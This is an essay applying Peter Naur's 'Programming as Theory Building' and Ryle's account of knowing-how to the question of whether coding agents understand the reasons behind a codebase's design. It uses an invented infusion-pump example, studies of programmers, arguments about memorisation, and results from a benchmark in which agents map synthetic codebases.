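# Does a Coding Model Hold a Theory of the Codebase It Maintains?

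## What Naur meant by the theory of a program

The theory of a program is the knowledge that lets a programmer explain how the program relates to the real-world activities it supports, justify its parts, and change it to meet new demands. The term comes from Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist who helped design the programming language ALGOL 60. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that building this knowledge is the main aim of programming, and that the code and its documentation are secondary.

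When Naur wrote in 1985, only people maintained programs. Language models now change large codebases too, and the usual evidence that they do it well is that the tests pass. In Naur's view, a change can work and still damage the program if whoever made it lacked the program's theory. Anyone who relies on a model to maintain software therefore has reason to ask whether the model has that theory.

### Two cases from practice

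Naur started from his own experience with large programs and first-hand accounts from others. In one case, group A had written a good compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run, for a language Naur calls L. Group B wanted a compiler for L + M, a modest extension of L, on a different computer, and decided to build on A's work. Under a contract between the groups, A gave B the annotated code, a good deal of written design discussion, and personal advice.

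B's programmers drafted ways of adding the new features and sent them to A for review. In several major cases, the drafts did not use facilities that the compiler's structure already offered, and instead patched that structure in ways that "effectively destroyed its power and simplicity". Members of A spotted the problem immediately and proposed simple solutions that fit the existing structure. B had documentation that discussed those facilities at length, and every reason to read it, but still did not see that it applied.

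With A's advice, B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in B's organisation later took over the compiler and worked on it without A's help. After about ten years, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that shapeless additions of many kinds had made it "entirely ineffective". Naur describes harm to the compiler's design and doesn't mention any wrong output.

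The other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production, which its producer adapted for each customer. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time for years, since the design stage. They diagnosed faults from memory and the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but they regularly got into difficulties. The fault-finders traced these difficulties to a poor understanding of the documentation and resolved them easily.

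Naur's two anecdotes, about the compiler and the monitoring system, are weak evidence for a general claim. He gives no comparison group, and A's programmers may simply have been better than B's. Elsewhere in the essay he dismisses published success stories about programming methods because nobody has tested the methods in controlled experiments, and his own anecdotes would fail that standard too. They are more useful as a careful description of one kind of failure, in which a competent team with good documents makes changes that work but spoil the design.

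### What Ryle meant by having a theory

Naur took the word "theory" from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and did not mean a set of axioms or a hypothesis to be tested. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) remarked that people can know their way about their own parish without being able to draw or read a map of it. Conversely, a soldier may accept every strategic principle in Clausewitz and still be a poor general, because accepting a principle does not guarantee seeing where it applies. A second principle about when to apply the first does not help, since the soldier must apply that one well too, which would take a third, and so on without end. Ryle concluded from this regress that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing that certain things are true.

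According to Ryle's *The Concept of Mind*, having a theory means being prepared either to tell it or to apply it when the occasion arises. Someone who has mastered Euclid can recite the theorems, and can also use them to solve new problems, meet objections, and work out the dimensions of a field. In one of Ryle's household examples, a person who has measured a floor and a carpet can lay the carpet the right way round and explain why it goes that way. Someone with a theory is ready to do many such things, and no single one of them amounts to having the theory. This makes it hard to test whether someone has a theory, because a test samples only a few of the things they should be able to do.

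For Naur, a person shows intelligence by doing something well and catching their own lapses, but having a theory also requires the ability to explain what they do, answer questions about it and argue about it. In his example from physics, a student who knows that force equals mass times acceleration must also see that a pendulum and a planet are both cases of it to have Newton's mechanics. Naur held that nobody can reduce such similarities, like those between two faces or two tunes, to criteria, and that rules therefore cannot express a theory. Group B's trouble fits this description, because it had an account of the compiler's facilities but did not recognise the new features as an occasion to use them.

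Philosophers still argue about the regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a revived "intellectualist" camp, which holds that knowing how is a kind of knowledge of facts. One reply to Ryle is that people use what they know without first contemplating it. Someone leaving a room, for example, turns the doorknob without first telling themselves that turning it will open the door. If the intellectualists are right, Naur loses one argument for his claim that a theory cannot be written down. His account of what a person with a theory can do does not depend on this dispute, and it is the part that lends itself to testing.

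### Three abilities, with an invented example

Naur argued that a programmer who has the theory can do three things that go beyond anything in the documents. An invented example illustrates them.

An infusion pump is a bedside machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. In a hypothetical pump, a nurse enters the rate on a screen, and the interface code refuses any rate above the maximum dose rate. It sends accepted rates to the motor driver, the code that turns the motor, which checks them against the maximum again using its own code and its own stored copy of the limit. The designers kept the checks separate so that a single fault, such as a corrupted value in memory or a bug in one comparison, cannot defeat both. The second check looks like duplication, and nobody wrote down the reason for it.

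A programmer who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the affairs of the world it helps to handle. They can say which aspect of the world each part of the code matches, and can find the code that matches any relevant aspect of the world. In the pump, the interface has a check because nurses mistype, and the motor driver has one because software and electronics fail. A reader who thinks only of nurses will see no reason for the check in the motor driver.

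The next ability is justification, which means the programmer can explain why each part is what it is. The explanation may draw on design rules and quantitative estimates, but Naur insisted that someone still has to judge which rules are relevant, and that this judgement rests on the programmer's direct knowledge. For example, "Do not duplicate code" is a sound rule, but whether it applies to these two comparisons depends on what they are for.

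The last ability is to respond constructively to a demand for change, which draws on the other two. Suppose a hospital asks for a lower maximum rate for children. A programmer who has the theory adds the new limit to each check separately. One without it sees the same comparison in two files and merges them into a single check in the interface, so that there is only one place to edit. The motor driver then runs at whatever rate it receives. The pump rejects excessive rates for children, as the hospital wanted, and every test passes, but the pump has lost its protection against a single fault.

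Naur observed that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways, all of them correct if judged only by the program's text and behaviour. Some of these ways extend the design naturally and others are foreign to it, but only someone who has the theory can understand the difference. Naur thought the long-term health of a program depended on that difference. He was therefore sceptical of the expectation that changes will cost little because text is easy to edit, since editing text was never the main cost.

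For Naur, a program lives while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and dies when that team breaks up, even if it goes on running and producing useful results. The death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Newcomers keep a program alive by working closely with people who already have the theory, much as a student learns an instrument under supervision. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a theory from documentation alone. His practical advice is milder. He held that revival is costly at best and may produce a theory that does not match the code, and that a new team usually does better to discard the old program and solve the problem afresh. Evidence can bear on this milder claim because it concerns cost and error.

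### What, how and why

People often use "understanding a codebase" to mean several kinds of knowledge that a person can have separately. Knowing what code does means being able to predict its behaviour, for example that the pump will refuse a rate above the limit. Anyone can find this out by reading the code closely or running it. Knowing how the code is structured means knowing which parts exist and which depend on which, for example that the interface sends commands to the motor driver and that both contain a comparison with a maximum. All of this information is in the program text too, although piecing it together can take days in a large system.

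It is harder to know why code is written the way it is, because the same text can result from several histories. If two files contain matching comparisons, reading them more carefully won't show whether the duplication is a safety measure, a hurried copy and paste, or a leftover from an older version in which the motor driver had no interface above it.

The design rationale for a decision consists of the reasons for it, the alternatives the designers rejected, and the conditions under which it holds. A design constraint is the limit that the decision places on later changes, whether or not anyone has written it down or tested it. For the pump, the rationale is that one fault must not defeat both checks, so later changes must not make the checks share code, memory or a stored limit.

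Naur's theory includes all of this knowledge and the readiness to use it. A programmer could learn that the two checks guard against single faults, repeat this correctly when asked, and a month later move the limit into one shared table that both checks read. Like the soldier with Clausewitz, that programmer knows the rationale as a fact but has failed to apply it.

### What studies of programmers add

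Researchers have studied how people understand programs since the late 1970s, mostly without Naur's vocabulary. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, recounts this history and divides the meaning of code into what it does, what it should do, and what its author intended. Researchers have never agreed on what understanding is, and in most experiments it is whatever the tasks measure. Wyrich notes that the few studies comparing common measures mostly found no correlation between them. Heinonen, Lehtelä and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts*, reviewed 187 studies of the internal pictures programmers form of a system, and also report no agreed account of what it means to understand a program. If measures of understanding don't correlate even for people, a machine's high score on one is a poor guide to how it would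 score on the others.

Détienne (1996), in *What model(s) for program understanding?*, discusses an older experiment that bears directly on the gap between knowing what a program does and knowing why. Nancy Pennington had expert programmers read short programs and then answer questions. They did better on control flow, the order in which the statements run, than on what the program was for. After they had modified the program, the pattern reversed. Making changes may have taught them the program's purpose, which would fit Naur's view, but so may the extra time they had spent with the program by then. As Détienne points out, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Détienne also quotes an observation by Koenemann and Robertson that for one modification it may be enough to know how a piece of code works, while for another it matters a great deal why someone chose that implementation.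 A maintainer who doesn't know why could therefore handle many changes before reaching one that requires knowing.

How programmers read a program also affects how well they understand it. Wyrich describes a study by Littman and colleagues in which some programmers traced the flow of data through the whole program before changing it, while others read only the parts that seemed relevant to the task. Those who traced the whole program learned how its components interact when it runs, and modified it more successfully. The programs in such experiments were small, however. Nobody can trace everything in a codebase of 200,000 lines, and programmers normally read only what they need.

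The best evidence that reasons are what programmers most often lack comes from *Maintaining Mental Models* (LaToza, Venolia and DeLine, 2006), which surveyed and interviewed developers at Microsoft. In the first survey, 66% of the 104 developers whose answers the study analysed called understanding the rationale behind a piece of code a serious problem, the highest figure for any of the nineteen problems listed. Only 17% said the same about understanding code they had written themselves a while ago. Also, 82% agreed that it takes a lot of effort to learn why code is implemented the way it is, compared with 69% for how it works and 62% for what it is meant to do.

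The developers turned first to the code and then to a colleague. Most avoided design documents, which were hard to find and often out of date. They rarely wrote down the answers they found, so the next person had to start again. Much of the theory at this large and successful software company was in people's heads, and the developers' complaints about effort suggest that Naur's cases were not unusual. However, the response rate was low (157 replies to 1,000 invitations in the first survey), and the complaints do not show that missing reasons ruin programs.

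LaToza (2020), in *Information Needs*, gives a small example of this problem. A developer finds a call to a function whose only purpose is to return a value, but the code ignores the value. Before deleting the call, the developer needs to know whether anything depends on it. The pump poses the same problem, but a mistake there could harm a patient.

### Coding agents, sessions and tests

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Training sets the model's internal parameters, which ordinary use does not change. A coding agent is a language model in a loop with tools. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of actions it can request, such as searching the codebase, opening a file, editing it or running the tests. When the model writes a request, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The loop ends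 when the model indicates that the task is finished or when it reaches a limit on time or cost. An agent typically searches for a few promising words and opens the files that turn up, so it too reads as needed.

The model's working context consists of what it has read and written during a single run, or session. The context has a maximum size, so in a long session the surrounding program usually drops or condenses older material. When the session ends, the context is lost, along with whatever the model worked out about the design, unless some of it was recorded in the code, in the description of a change, or in a file of notes for later sessions. The next session starts with the same parameters and the repository, which holds the code and its history of changes. Training may have given the model some knowledge of a famous open-source project, but probably none of a manufacturer's private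 pump software. Naur's fault-finders had worked continuously on one system for years, and nothing in the basic design of an agent corresponds to that.

Developers mostly evaluate coding agents with tests, using a method that the benchmark SWE-bench made standard after its release in 2023. Its tasks come from bug reports and feature requests that human developers had already resolved in open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the codebase as it stood before the human fix, and produces a patch, which is a set of edits. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass with the human fix, so they show whether the agent solved the reported problem. Tests in the second group already passed on the old code, so if one now fails, the patch has caused a regression, meaning it broke something that used to work. The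 patch succeeds only if every test in both groups passes. The agent never sees the tests that came with the human fix, which keeps it from writing code merely to satisfy them.

Suppose the children's limit for the pump were a task of this kind. The new tests would enter a rate that is safe for an adult but too high for a child, and check that the pump rejects it. The old tests would check that the motor stays still at rates above the adult maximum and turns at rates below it. A patch that adds the limit to both checks and a patch that merges the checks would both pass every test and receive the same score. A different test would tell them apart by corrupting the command on its way to the motor driver and checking that the motor still doesn't run too fast. But the person most likely to think of writing that test already knows why there are two checks.

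## Arguments about whether a language model could hold a theory

Naur compared people with documents and did not discuss machines that learn. His account still supplies most of an argument that no language model could hold the theory of a program, however many tests its patches pass:

- Holding the theory depends on recognising similarities between situations in the world, such as the likeness between a new demand and something the program already handles.
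- Nobody can state these similarities as rules or criteria.
- A language model has only text to work from.
- Therefore a language model cannot hold the theory.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a system can get nothing from text except the rules and facts that people stated in it. Much of the dispute is about whether that assumption is true.

### Gauer's case against models

Dave Gauer (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, argues bluntly that language models do not have theories, and admits that this is an argument from authority. Models can seem to have a theory because they explain programs and answer questions about them, but Gauer calls this an illusion. In Gauer's view, people develop theories by doing the work, whereas models "ingest the output of work", and the text that comes out of theory-building can never be the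 theory itself. Gauer borrows an example from Ryle, in which a farmer who has made a path can stroll along it easily but did not make it by strolling. Similarly, a model trained on finished code and prose has seen what people produce once they have a theory, but has not done the work of building one.

Gauer is right that text is not a theory, but that doesn't settle what a reader might build from text. A student who reads mechanics textbooks and works through the exercises can often solve a problem about a pendulum, which the books can't do on their own. The claim that models do not do the work is more useful, because people can check it against what coding agents do.

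In *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus (2026) analysed 29,260 logged runs of the coding agents he used between February and October 2026. About a quarter of the lines of code the agents wrote were in throwaway programs, which they ran once to find something out. To see whether the findings ended up in code the agents kept, Monperrus searched later edits for distinctive numbers and names that had first appeared in the output of a program the agents had run. He found them in 11.6% of 24,957 edits, compared with 0.12% when he paired each session with output from an unrelated project.

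Monperrus also reports that, of the lines they kept, agents learned "at least 27.9%" in this way. That number is less reliable, because it counts every line of an edit in which a single such name or number appears, and the logs come from one researcher's prototypes. Even so, the agents ran experiments and used the results, which is work in Gauer's sense. This work may not yield a theory, though, because running a program shows how it behaves but seldom why someone designed it that way.

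### Similarity without rules

Naur relied on the historian Thomas Kuhn for the role of similarity in science. Kuhn held that scientists learn largely from exemplars, which are solved problems that serve as models for new ones. *What can cognitive science tell us about scientific revolutions?* (Bird, 2012) retells Kuhn's account of students who read a chapter and understand it perfectly, but cannot do the exercises until they see that a problem resembles one they have already met. Kuhn thought that no set of rules could replace this knowledge, but that it was systematic and open to correction.

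Bird, writing in 2012, before large language models, then observes that artificial neural networks also learn from exemplars, well enough to recognise faces and speech. Face recognition is one of Naur's examples. Nobody gives such a network criteria for deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Training adjusts its numerical parameters until its outputs fit the examples, and the sense of similarity, if that is the right name for it, lies in those parameters.

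So the premise about rules can be true without counting against a trained network. It counts against a system whose builders write its knowledge down as explicit rules, as the builders of expert systems tried to do in Naur's day. A network's parameters are a finite file, so in a strict sense somebody has expressed the similarity, and Naur's statement that a theory "could not conceivably be expressed" is too strong. But a programmer cannot find out when two faces match by reading the parameters, so Naur's claim about documentation still holds.

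*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) contrasts two explanations of why people cannot put such knowledge into rules. According to the sociologist Harry Collins, the physics of riding a bicycle can be fully explained, but people cannot compute fast enough to ride by the rules. The paper argues instead that separate if-then rules have the wrong form for quantities that vary continuously and depend on one another. Under either explanation, a neural network is better suited to such knowledge than a rule book is.

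There is also evidence that some knowledge experts can't explain can still be put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes using language models to find patterns in experts' decisions and turn them into concrete steps for novices. If this works widely, more knowledge can be put into words than Naur supposed. He would presumably reply, following Ryle, that a novice must still judge when the steps apply. For example, the reason for the infusion pump's two checks fits in a sentence (one fault must not defeat both), but it is hard to list the future changes to which that reason applies.

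None of this shows that a language model recognises the right similarities in a program. Bird cites a finding that physics experts group problems by the principle that solves them, while beginners group them by the kinds of object involved. A network could learn to group either way. In the pump example, a beginner would group the two comparisons because they look alike, while an expert would group the children's limit with the adult one because both need the same protection.

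Leaving both checks in place does not show that a model sees the resemblance. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) applies a distinction from the philosopher Martin Davies to this problem. A system may represent a rule explicitly, which neural networks do not do, or it may merely conform to the rule, which shows little because the same behaviour conforms to many rules. Keeping the pump's checks separate conforms to "preserve protection against single faults" and equally to "change as few lines as possible". Davies's notion of tacit knowledge falls between the two, requiring a causal structure inside the system that explains the conformity, but no stated rule. On that view, Naur's premise leaves room for a model to know a design constraint tacitly, but a few correct patches are not enough to establish that it does.

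### What text can supply

The remaining premise is that a model has only text, whereas Naur's similarities hold between aspects of the world. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) traces the opposing idea to linguists of the 1950s, who proposed that the contexts in which a word occurs reveal much of its meaning. Later systems gave each word a list of numbers, learned by predicting which words appear near each other. Taking the numbers for "king", subtracting those for "man" and adding those for "woman" gave a result close to the numbers for "queen", although nobody had explicitly taught the systems about monarchs or gender.

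A sceptic can answer that such results reflect only how people use words. Philosophers call this the problem of grounding, and word arithmetic will not solve it. For software maintenance, the problem is narrower. The pump's programmers have probably never treated a patient, but they know from standards, incident reports and conversations that tired nurses mistype rates and that memory can become corrupted. If second-hand knowledge is good enough for them, a model cannot be disqualified merely because it got the same information from text. The programmers do have the advantage that they have pressed wrong buttons themselves and can visit a ward and watch. If that experience matters to the program, they should make better decisions than the model about what is important.

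Naur wrote that only someone who "understands the whole world" can decide which parts of it are relevant to a program. No programmer meets that standard if it is read literally. A looser reading requires broad common knowledge, which is where training on an enormous amount of text helps a model most.

The premise about text is much stronger for local knowledge. A model may have been trained on a thousand discussions of redundant safety checks and still have no information about why this manufacturer put two in this pump, because nobody wrote it down. A newly hired engineer is in the same position. Naur's remedy for the engineer was to work alongside people who already have the theory. A model can do something similar if a colleague corrects it as it works, but the engineer, unlike the model, will still remember the correction next month.

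### Weights, context, files or team

In claims that a model has or lacks a theory, "the model" can mean several things. One is the model's weights, its internal parameters, which do not change during a session. Burke (2026), in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, concludes from this that, if Naur is right, the model cannot learn the theory and the programmer keeps the whole responsibility for building and carrying it. For a private codebase, that conclusion is sound about the weights, which may hold general skill in reading designs but do not hold that codebase's design unless someone trains the model on it.

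A model may still hold a theory while a session lasts. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, argues that anyone can watch agents build one. Their logs are full of guesses about how a system works, tests of those guesses, and revisions. Goedecke often races agents to find a bug and sometimes loses, and he refuses to believe that anyone can debug a million-line codebase without building a theory. He is less sure about changes to code. Agents that make working changes may only be matching patterns from training, or they may have "local theories" that work as long as nobody stacks too many of them. He leaves open whether agents can build a working theory of any codebase, including a very unusual one.

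The debugging logs are useful evidence, but they mostly record guesses about what the code does and how, which an agent can test by running the program. Running the pump's program can't show whether the second check is a safety measure or a leftover, because the program runs identically either way. Goedecke's experience with agents is also a reason for caution. He estimates that about 80% of what his agents produce doesn't fit his understanding of the system, and that only about 10% ends up in his finished work.

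Goedecke's main complaint is that agents cannot retain a theory, so they must rebuild it in every session, which Naur advised new teams to avoid. He thinks Naur overstated how difficult this is for large programs, and calls it a minor miracle that agents do as well as they do. If the session's context holds the theory, then in Naur's terms the program is revived and dies several times a day.

Monperrus draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that the theory must exist outside the agents' minds, mainly in code. A theory in code has the advantage that others can inspect it, run it and check it again later. Monperrus presents his position as a direct denial of Naur's.

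That argument does not establish that the theory must survive in the code, because the theory may simply be lost if agents forget everything. Monperrus concedes that the reasons behind a choice are not executable. They are recorded in comments and names, which no test checks, and his example is a comment explaining why a safety margin has the value it does. Among the 41 repositories in his workspace that agents had written entirely, 33 had no test suite, so even the executable part of the theory often went unchecked.

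Monperrus and Naur are also partly talking about different things. Monperrus adopts Karl Popper's notion of knowledge without a knower, the kind found in libraries, whereas Naur's theory is a readiness to explain and change things. Monperrus describes running code as Ryle's "knowing how" in written form. The pump's code embodies how to refuse an excessive rate, but not how to modify the pump, which was the know-how Naur cared about.

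Burke contrasts Naur with the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who held that good writing can convey a program's theory very well. Knuth's "literate programming" therefore interleaves code with an essay explaining it. Burke has built a programming environment on this idea for people and agents to share, but leaves experiments to later work. Even if Knuth is right, someone reading a file still has to apply the theory it describes.

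The last candidate for what holds the theory is the whole arrangement of people, tools and files. *Holding A Theory*, an essay by codepoetics, describes a theory as spread over people, organisations, source files and running systems, rather than held in one programmer's mind, as Naur pictured it. In this account, a language model lacks a theory of the program but is "inhumanly good" at following the traces of one in the code. Codepoetics attributes group B's trouble with Naur's compiler to not knowing which information mattered for the task, and sees the same failure when someone puts a model to work on an unfamiliar system without guidance.

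This is probably the best description of how firms now use agents, and it explains how Goedecke can get good software out of tools whose work he mostly rejects. But it makes it easy to avoid asking whether the model itself holds a theory. A team can hold the theory while its agent contributes none of it, and nobody will notice until the one engineer who understood the pump retires. A useful test therefore has to specify which part of the system it is testing. Starting a fresh session removes what the context held, deleting the notes removes what the files held, and withholding human review removes the team. If performance collapses at one of these steps, the theory was in whatever that step removed.

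### Stored answers

If having a theory is a readiness to do things, as Ryle held, behavioural tests are the natural evidence for it. Gauer adopts Ryle's definition but dismisses what models do as appearance. This is a problem because, by that definition, anything that could do everything the holder of a theory can do would have the theory. Gauer could reply that models will fail once people test them widely enough, which is a reasonable prediction but doesn't show that they can't succeed.

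The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued against judging intelligence by behaviour alone, as the Turing test does. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing, so Block imagined a large team listing all those in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine responds sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block said it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence was the team's. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

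In a software version of this thought experiment, someone lists every change request up to a page long and stores with each one the patch that the original designers would have approved. A machine that looked up its patches in this list would pass every test of its ability to maintain the program, but it would have no theory of the program.

Nobody could build either machine. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences in an hour-long conversation. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block needs only a possible counterexample, however, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Someone deciding whether to trust a real model with a pump needs to know whether storage is a likely explanation of its score. Shieber,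 in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), defends such tests against Block by arguing that no memorising machine could pass a Turing test. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objects to Block on different grounds, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence.

A version of Block's worry still applies in practice, because a real test is much shorter than an hour of free conversation. Millière and Buckner propose treating the claim that models only retrieve stored answers as a null hypothesis, to be kept until evidence rules it out. They note that neural networks can memorise millions of randomly assigned labels, which follow no principle that could be learned. If a test question was in the training data, a correct answer is as little evidence of understanding as one from a student who had found the answer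 key. But Millière and Buckner think models also blend patterns from training into new outputs.

Testing a model on new cases helps to show whether it has memorised answers or can work them out. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 contains no answer to 13 × 12, but models are trained on so much text that it is hard to know which cases are new to them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a model that first memorised answers, then learned a general algorithm for computing them and discarded the memorised parts, so early memorisation does not rule out later understanding. For code, the obvious precaution is to test the model on a private codebase, with a requirement that someone invented after its training ended. The model cannot have memorised a patch for that requirement, so Block's objection that the machine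 merely echoes its makers is weaker.

Block also sketched a machine that stores fewer conversations and supplements them with tricks like those of an early program that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such as "father". This kind of machine is the more realistic danger with coding agents. An agent might copy the style of neighbouring code, make the smallest edit that works, and leave alone anything near the word "safety". Those habits would preserve the pump's two checks in many tests, including new ones.

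### Predictions that a test could check

An experimenter can distinguish habits of this kind from a theory by changing the reason for a design while keeping the code the same. Naur did not propose such a test, but it follows from his view that justification guides modification. Suppose the experimenter prepares two copies of the pump's repository with identical code. In the background material for copy A, the second check guards against single faults. In copy B, the check is left over from a version that had no interface, and separate hardware now protects against excessive rates. For each copy, the experimenter asks the agent to add a children's limit and remove whatever duplication the design allows.

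An agent with the theory should usually keep the checks separate in A and merge them in B. Because a model's edits vary from run to run, the experimenter repeats each version many times and computes D = p(A) − p(B), where p is the proportion of runs that keep the checks separate. A large D shows that the stated reason affected the edit. D is about zero for an agent that works from the code alone, and also for one that always keeps the checks separate, even though that agent never makes a dangerous change.

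The background material must not tell the agent which edit to make, and should avoid words that hint at it. A useful control is a pair of versions that differ only in an irrelevant fact, such as who supplied the motor. D should then stay near zero. The test measures only whether an agent uses a reason it has been given, not whether it could have discovered the reason or would still have it in a later session.

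The table applies the same approach to the three abilities that Naur listed, with the changed reason as a fourth.

| Ability | Prediction if the agent holds the theory | Possible measurement | What else could produce a good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relate the program to the world | It matches parts of the code to the activities they serve, and activities to code | Share of correct matches in both directions, judged by the program's designers | General knowledge of similar programs |
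| Justify each part | It gives the designers' actual reason, or reports that the available material does not reveal one | Agreement with the designers, especially where the usual reason is not the real one | A stock reason that happens to fit |
| Respond to a new demand | Its change respects design constraints that the request does not mention | New requirements on private code, with hidden tests of those constraints, such as corrupting a command on its way to the motor driver | Habits such as copying nearby code or making the smallest edit |
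| Adjust when the reason changes but the code does not | It makes different changes in the two versions | A large D over many runs, and a D near zero when only an irrelevant fact differs | A reaction to key words in the background material |

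## Tests that ask the model to describe and explain the system

Naur expected a programmer who has a program's theory to be able to explain the program and justify its parts. The simplest way to test whether a model can do either is to ask it. Questions can also test whether it knows the reasons for the code's design, which ordinary tests of a patch don't check. But a description can be better or worse than the knowledge behind it. In Ryle's example, parishioners can find the church without being able to draw a map. A stranger could still get lost even after copying the map perfectly.

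### Mapping an unfamiliar codebase

*Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) tested whether coding agents can work out the structure of a codebase they have never seen. A program generated three small Python codebases, so the full structure is known and models can't rely on memory of a real project. Each codebase has 27 to 30 modules (files of code) that form a pipeline, which passes data through a series of processing stages. File names such as "mod_a.py" don't reveal what the files do, and a few files are leftovers that the pipeline doesn't use.

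The agent can take up to 20 actions. It can open a file, look up a function's short description, or search for a word. A search returns only locations, so reading what it found takes another action. After every three actions, the surrounding program interrupts the agent and prompts it to write out a map of the modules, the dependencies between them, and the rules they obey, which does not count toward the 20.

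The dependencies fall into four kinds. About two-thirds are imports, where one file names another that it needs. The rest are function calls from one module to another (17%), stages that the program loads from a list in a configuration file (9%), and cases where one module's output feeds another (7%). An agent that only follows imports will miss about a third of the dependencies.

The generator also plants 15 or 16 constraints in each codebase. For example, one forbids the stages from importing each other directly, and others require data to pass through certain steps in order. Some of the planted items are purposes, which are the reasons for parts of the design. Every constraint leaves at least one trace in a test, the documentation, or the structure of the code.

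Sapunov scores the maps with three standard measures. Precision is the share of the reported dependencies that are real, and recall is the share of the real dependencies that the agent reported. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose the infusion pump's software has ten dependencies and an agent lists five, of which four are real. Precision is 4/5 = 0.8, recall is 4/10 = 0.4, and F1 is 0.64/1.2, or about 0.53. When precision and recall differ, F1 is closer to the lower number than to the higher one, so an agent that lists only one correct dependency has perfect precision but a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of about 0.18.

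The table gives averages over the three codebases. The baseline, the best of several simple scripts, opens the configuration files first and then follows imports, and it does not report constraints.

| Agent | Precision | Recall | Dependency F1 | Constraint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.782 | 0.597 | 0.676 | 0.739 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.983 | 0.502 | 0.664 | 0.778 |
| Rule-based baseline | 0.736 | 0.475 | 0.577 | 0 |
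| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.642 | 0.373 | 0.470 | 0.517 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.764 | 0.212 | 0.321 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.000 | 0.138 | 0.242 | 0.376 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.897 | 0.080 | 0.147 | 0.125 |

Two models beat the script by about 0.1. The other four scored below even the 0.538 of a second script, which opened files at random and listed their imports. Neither script has a theory of the codebase, so a dependency score in this range is weak evidence that a model has one.

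The models look better on the dependencies that take some interpretation. GPT-5.3-Codex found 31% of the data flows and 15% of the function calls between modules, while the scripts found none of either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no data flows, although it had read the file that runs the pipeline. Even a perfect score here would mostly show knowledge of how the code is structured, which is all in the program text. Only the constraints come close to testing whether a model knows why the code is built that way.

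### How the asking changes the answer

The constraint scores depend heavily on how the request is worded. Sapunov had earlier asked for constraints using generic fields without explaining what belonged in each, and every model scored zero. The new wording defined the fields and gave a worked example for each type of constraint, and the best score rose to 0.78 with the same models and codebases.

Part of this jump surely comes from formatting. Under strict matching, where every field must agree exactly with the answer key, the scores are still close to zero. The 0.78 comes from a relaxed comparison that allows differences in how a model writes a file path. But a worked example of each type also shows the agent what types of rule to look for. An engineer who is told that some components in the pump must stay independent of each other already has much of the explanation for the two dose checks.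 In real maintenance, nobody provides a list of rule types. The score also pools all the constraints, so it doesn't show how many of the planted purposes the models found.

Wording also affected dependency scores. The new request raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 0.14 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by only about 0.03, which changed the apparent gap between them. When Sapunov checked 40 dependencies that Gemini 2.5 Flash had wrongly reported, only two were invented. In 45% of them, the model had confused the dependency types, typically by reporting both an import and a function call where the code did both. The instructions had not said which to choose.

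Asking for a map also affects what the agent does next. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.676 when its earlier maps stayed in its context, 0.538 when Sapunov asked only for a final map, and 0.464 when he collected the intermediate maps but deleted each one from the context. On one codebase, a more structured request exposed gaps in the agent's map, and the agent then opened four more stage files. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, keeping the maps barely changed the dependency score (0.469, against 0.480 with only a final map), but the constraint score was 0.516 with the maps and 0.273 without them.

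In another of Sapunov's results, giving GPT-5.3-Codex every file at once, instead of letting it explore, lowered its dependency F1 from 0.676 to 0.457, but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.469 to 0.696. Sapunov suggests that GPT-5.3-Codex suffers from information overload. However, a model that receives all the files at once draws only one map, so it has no earlier maps to build on. A fairer comparison is with exploration that ends in a single map, where GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.538. This reduces the gap from 0.219 to 0.081, which is smaller than the variation between codebases. Building on earlier maps therefore probably explains more of GPT-5.3-Codex's higher score with exploration than the exploring itself does. Gemini 2.5 Flash still does much better when given all the files at once.

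Some maps got worse as the agent read more. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 of 0.33 after nine actions and then dropped 12 correct dependencies from its map between one request and the next. Gemini 3 Flash tended to list only the three to five modules it had looked at most recently. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smallest of the Gemini models, never lost a correct dependency. Sapunov suspects that the unstable models write a new summary at each request instead of updating the previous map. If so, they may still have the missing knowledge in some form, and examining their internal activations would be a better way to find it than asking for another map.

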